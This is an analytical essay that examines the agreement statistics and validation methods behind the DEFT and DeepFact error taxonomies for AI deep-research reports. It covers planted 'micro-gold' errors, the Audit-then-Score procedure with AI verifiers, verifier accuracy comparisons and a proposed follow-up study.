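The OPPO team tested DEFT, the 14-category failure taxonomy, on runs by two systems that they had left out when building it. Four experts assessed the runs. The team compared the experts' labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and reported Krippendorff's alpha for each of the taxonomy's three broad groups.

| System | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
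| OpenManus | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| WebThinker | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

These are good figures, but they cover only the three groups. Suppose two annotators choose the same group for 85% of failures, and within a shared group they choose the same category 60% of the time. They then agree on the category for 0.85 × 0.60 = 51% of failures. With DEFT's published frequencies, kappa would be 0.77 for the groups and only 0.45 for the 14 categories. Annotators could therefore reach an alpha of 0.8 for the groups and still often confuse categories within a group, such as Lack of Analytical Depth and Limited Analytical Scope in the reasoning group.

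The figures also compare a model with people, which is the right comparison for deciding whether the model can do the counting, but they don't measure how well the experts agreed with one another. These two kinds of agreement can differ. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a person and a model reached a kappa (κ) of 0.81 on the names of failures reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the check between people gave 0.65 for failure types, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same items. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), agreement between people was the higher of the two. Two people sorting 300 wrong answers into six types agreed on 71.0% of them (κ = 0.588), but labels assigned by fixed rules matched the final human labels only 51.3% of the time (κ = 0.355). The researchers use the automatic labels only for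 overall patterns.

The OPPO team's second argument for DEFT is that failures are spread fairly evenly over its three groups, which they take as a sign that the taxonomy covers a diverse range of problems. But a sound taxonomy should give a lopsided result if the failures are lopsided, and assigning failures to the groups at random would give an almost perfect balance. The balance also depends on which categories the team put in each group. If they had put Strategic Content Fabrication under retrieval, close to where DeepFact's scheme puts invented sources, retrieval's share of failures would rise from 33% to 52% and generation's would fall from 39% to 20%, without any change to the 14 categories. Of those categories, the five most common account for 68% of failures and the rarest for 0.9%.

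Their third argument is that certain categories tend to occur together, such as poor retrieval and shallow analysis. They conclude that shallow analysis "stems directly from poor retrieval". In DeepFact's terms this is a Causal Projection, because a correlation can't establish that one causes the other. A difficult task could cause both faults, and a labeller who has just recorded poor retrieval may be more likely to call the analysis shallow.

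### How the DeepFact experiment worked

Huang and colleagues tested specialists' reliability by giving them some claims whose correct verdicts were already known and counting how many they got right. They chose this method because, in their pilot study, a second annotator from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

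The specialists were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as a first author in their field and had reviewed papers. They wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well, and the three deep research systems produced reports on them. Each specialist then chose one report from each system. Fifteen reports at three per specialist implies only five specialists, so one unusually careful or careless checker could noticeably change the results.

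Huang and colleagues checked only a sample of the claims in these reports. They first set quotas by importance, for example 40% of the sample for claims at the top of their five-point scale and none for irrelevant ones. SmolAgents, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1, then gave each claim a provisional verdict. A claim that it marked as supported got a weight w of 1, and any other claim got a higher weight ρ. Within a level of importance, the chance of drawing claim j was

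wⱼ / Σw.

This weighting is why the 27.0% of natural claims found unsupported isn't a general error rate. Suppose a level contains 80 claims that the agent passed, of which 10% are wrong, and 20 that it flagged, of which 50% are wrong. The true error rate is 18%. If ρ is 3, flagged claims make up 60 / (60 + 80) ≈ 43% of the sample instead of 20%, and the sample's error rate is

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 10% ≈ 27%.

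These numbers are invented, and the real distortion could be smaller or larger. Counting each flagged claim as one third of a claim would correct it, bringing the estimate back to 18%. The questions would still affect the estimate, because the specialists had to write ones that required combining several sources, and such systems fail more often on that kind of task.

The final test set had 621 claims, of which 143 had known verdicts. Huang and colleagues call these 143 claims "micro-gold". They made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence, such as the swap of Guo and Forsberg, the inflated count of resistance genes and the promotion of grit to "primary factor". The specialists didn't know which claims were micro-gold, and their pay depended on passing this hidden check.

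### Specialists alone and as auditors

Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the known claims, despite reporting high confidence. They then went through three rounds of a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI verifier checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the verifier's evidence becomes a challenge to that label.
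3. The specialist compares the two cases and keeps or changes the label.
4. The revised labels become the new version of the benchmark, and only then does the verifier get a score.

Each round used a stronger verifier than the last. The specialists were told that they and the verifier could both be wrong, but not how good the verifier was. The last column of the table follows from the counts, because the specialists could have been right about any number, from 0 to 23, of the 23 known claims without a planted error.

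| Verifier audited | Accuracy | Correct out of 143 | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 87 | 53% to 73% |
| SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 115 | 77% to 96% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 122 | 83% to 100% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 130 | 89% to 100% |

Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored at least 120/143 = 83.9%, which is higher than the specialists scored alone or in their first round of auditing. This doesn't make the specialists' work worse than useless, since most of the natural claims were supported and nobody had told them that most of the known ones were false. The 60.8% mainly measures how many planted errors they noticed. With only 23 other claims, it shows very little about how often specialists reject a true sentence, and a checker who became more suspicious of everything would appear to improve.

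The results of the first audit show where the improvement came from. Huang and colleagues give them as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Specialist's first verdict | Verifier's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The verifier alone was right on 104 claims and the specialists alone on 87, but together they were right on 115. The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and resisted most of the bad ones, so they weren't just copying the verifier. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by members of the team, attributes this result to the change of task. A specialist starting from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete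 cases.

The procedure's weakness is that it audits only disputes, so it misses mistakes that the specialist and verifier share. None of the 16 such errors in the bottom row was corrected in that round, and only a better verifier can expose them later.

The experiment also lacked a control group. The specialists returned to disputed claims up to three times, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look or from familiarity with the reports. Comparison with a group that rechecked the same claims without seeing the verifier's reasons would have shown how much the reasons themselves helped.

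The first, unaided round took 65.5% of the specialists' time. The three audits together took only 34.5%, because the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. Huang and colleagues also calculated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if the specialists had audited three quarters of the disputes, and 76.2% if they had audited one quarter.

About a month later, the specialists reviewed the claims again. With all the verifiers' reasons now in view, they gave the same verdict as before on 92.7% of the claims without a known answer. They accepted the official verdict on 99.3% of the claims with a known answer. Both checks are lenient, because the first compares the specialists' verdicts with their own earlier ones, and in the second the specialists were told how each claim had been constructed. The second check still gives some reassurance that the planted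 errors were real.

### How the verifiers did

Huang and colleagues then scored several verifiers against the final labels, counting each verdict only as supported or unsupported.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen3-32B | 72.5% |
| GPT Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% |
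| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | 68.8% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% |

The bottom four are older fact-checking programs that judge small pieces of a sentence, mostly from search excerpts. About 60% of the test claims were supported, so passing every claim would have scored about 60%, more than any of the four did. These programs tend to reject a claim when they can't find a passage that states it, and such a passage rarely exists for a sentence in a research report. VeriScore passed only 37% of the supported claims.

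GPT Researcher has the opposite fault. It passed 98.9% of the supported claims, but the published figures imply that it caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 passed 88.2% of the supported claims and caught more than three quarters of the unsupported ones. It led GPT Researcher by 14.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 23.3, which Huang and colleagues estimated by repeatedly resampling the fifteen reports. The ranking of methods is more useful than the scores because the models are old.

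DeepFact-Eval had an advantage, though, because it was the challenger in the last two audits. The specialists had already read its arguments and changed some labels because of them, so part of its accuracy against those labels reflects its own influence on them. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the tendencies of the verifiers involved, and they plan periodic checks by experts. The planted errors are less affected by this problem because their correct verdicts were fixed in advance.

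Tests on older datasets help somewhat, because DeepFact-Eval hadn't influenced their labels. It matched 84.6% of 188 labels in SciFact, the dataset with the disputed claim about CHEK2. Huang and colleagues reviewed the 29 disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. They credited it with 12 cases in which the abstract didn't justify SciFact's label. Experts could settle ten of the other 17 and preferred DeepFact-Eval's explanation in four of those ten, so Huang and colleagues credited it with 40% of the 17.

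Such a review can only raise the score. Nobody rechecked the 159 claims on which DeepFact-Eval and SciFact agreed, so any that both got wrong still count as correct. A label may also be true even if its abstract doesn't justify it. The experts preferred SciFact's explanation in six of the ten cases they could settle, which suggests that the real accuracy is between the two figures.

### What planted errors can't show

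The experiment plants errors to test checkers and verifiers. It can't show that the taxonomy is complete, however many errors are planted, because each one is made to fit a type already on the list. If the list lacked a type for satire read as sincere, for example, nobody would plant such an error, and the test would not reveal the gap.

They also can't show how common each type is, because whoever plants the errors chooses the mix. This affects even the measurement of checkers. With pᵢ for the share of errors of type i and dᵢ for the chance that a checker notices one,

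share of errors noticed = Σpᵢdᵢ.

Suppose checkers notice 90% of distorted numbers and 40% of overgeneralisations. If 80% of the planted errors are distorted numbers and the rest are overgeneralisations, checkers will notice 80% of them overall. If the proportions are reversed in real reports, the same checkers will notice only 50% of the errors.

Some types of error are also much harder to plant than others. Changing a few words can swap two names or remove a qualifier, but it can't easily create Omitted Counter-Evidence or Biased Sampling, because those errors depend on what the system collected for the whole report. A test based on edited sentences will therefore mostly contain errors that are visible in a single sentence.

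Liu and colleagues went further by checking their types against real errors. They drafted the types by deliberately distorting citations, as Huang and colleagues did for their known claims, and refined them by comparing them with earlier schemes. They then searched published papers and found a real example of every type except "Other", their category for errors that fit no other type. This shows that people do make each kind of error, and the search would have exposed any type that was only hypothetical.

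This doesn't show that the types cover most real errors, because the search for errors started from the types. Only 18 of the 949 incorrect citations in the dataset (1.9%) are classed as "Other", but that share is low partly because of the method. For one of the two data sources, annotators created errors by following the type definitions. For the other, they labelled distortions from an existing dataset that had also helped to shape the types. DEFT's saturation check rightly started from new runs, but it used too few of them.

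### Whether the types help anyone

There is little direct evidence that naming an error's type helps people find or correct it. The best sign is the small test in which far more scientists noticed invented citation details when they had a list of questions than when they didn't. All of them used the list second, so practice may explain some of the difference. DeepFact's checkers had definitions of the error types while they worked, but no comparison group worked without them.

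The results for AI models suggest that detecting an error and naming its type are partly separate skills, so a model could detect wrong citations fairly well and still give an editor the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on their dataset, most of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning improved their scores by an average of 13.0 points when they had to choose among the nine error types and "correct", but by only 1.4 points when the same answers were reduced to "correct" or "incorrect". The scores are macro-F1, which counts rare and common categories equally.

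### A study of the 22 types

The DeepFact paper reports neither how often the specialists chose each error category nor whether a second person would have chosen the same one. Huang and colleagues presented the work at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026 with the same headline figures for accuracy. The missing figures would require a study designed for the purpose:

1. Collect reports from current systems on many subjects, including some that played no part in the pilot study, such as history and law. Keep the trajectories.
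2. Draw claims at random, or record each claim's chance of selection so that the weighting can be undone.
3. Have two specialists check each claim, and use an AI verifier to challenge both of them.
4. Ask them to describe each error in their own words before they see any types, so that the list can't influence what they notice.
5. Have three other people assign types independently. They can choose several types or "none of these", first from the report and its sources, and then with the trajectory.
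6. Publish the counts, the agreement for each type and a table of which types people confuse.
7. Give the errors to editors, half of whom also see the type, and compare how many they correct and how long they take.

The test would no longer be circular if people could choose "none of these". If none of n randomly chosen errors falls outside the list, the share of errors that the list misses is probably below about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That limit would be about 5% for 60 errors and 1% for 300. Comparing the answers people give with and without the trajectory would also show how many collection errors they can recognise from the report alone.

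Reliable figures for each error type require a larger sample. Finding an average of 20 errors for each of 22 types would mean finding 440 errors, which requires checking about 2,200 claims if one in five is wrong. At DeepFact's rate of about 25 minutes per claim, having two specialists check every claim would take nearly 1,900 hours in total and cost about $56,000 at DeepFact's average pay of $30 an hour. This estimate excludes the time needed to assign each error a type.

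It would take much less work to start with the roughly 135 natural errors that DeepFact's specialists have already found. Each has a verdict and a written rationale, so a second person could assign types without repeating the research. If that person assigned 80% of the errors to the same stage as the specialists did, and the stages occurred in the same proportions as in the earlier example, kappa would be 0.68, plus or minus about 0.11. Most individual types would still have too few errors to measure agreement reliably.
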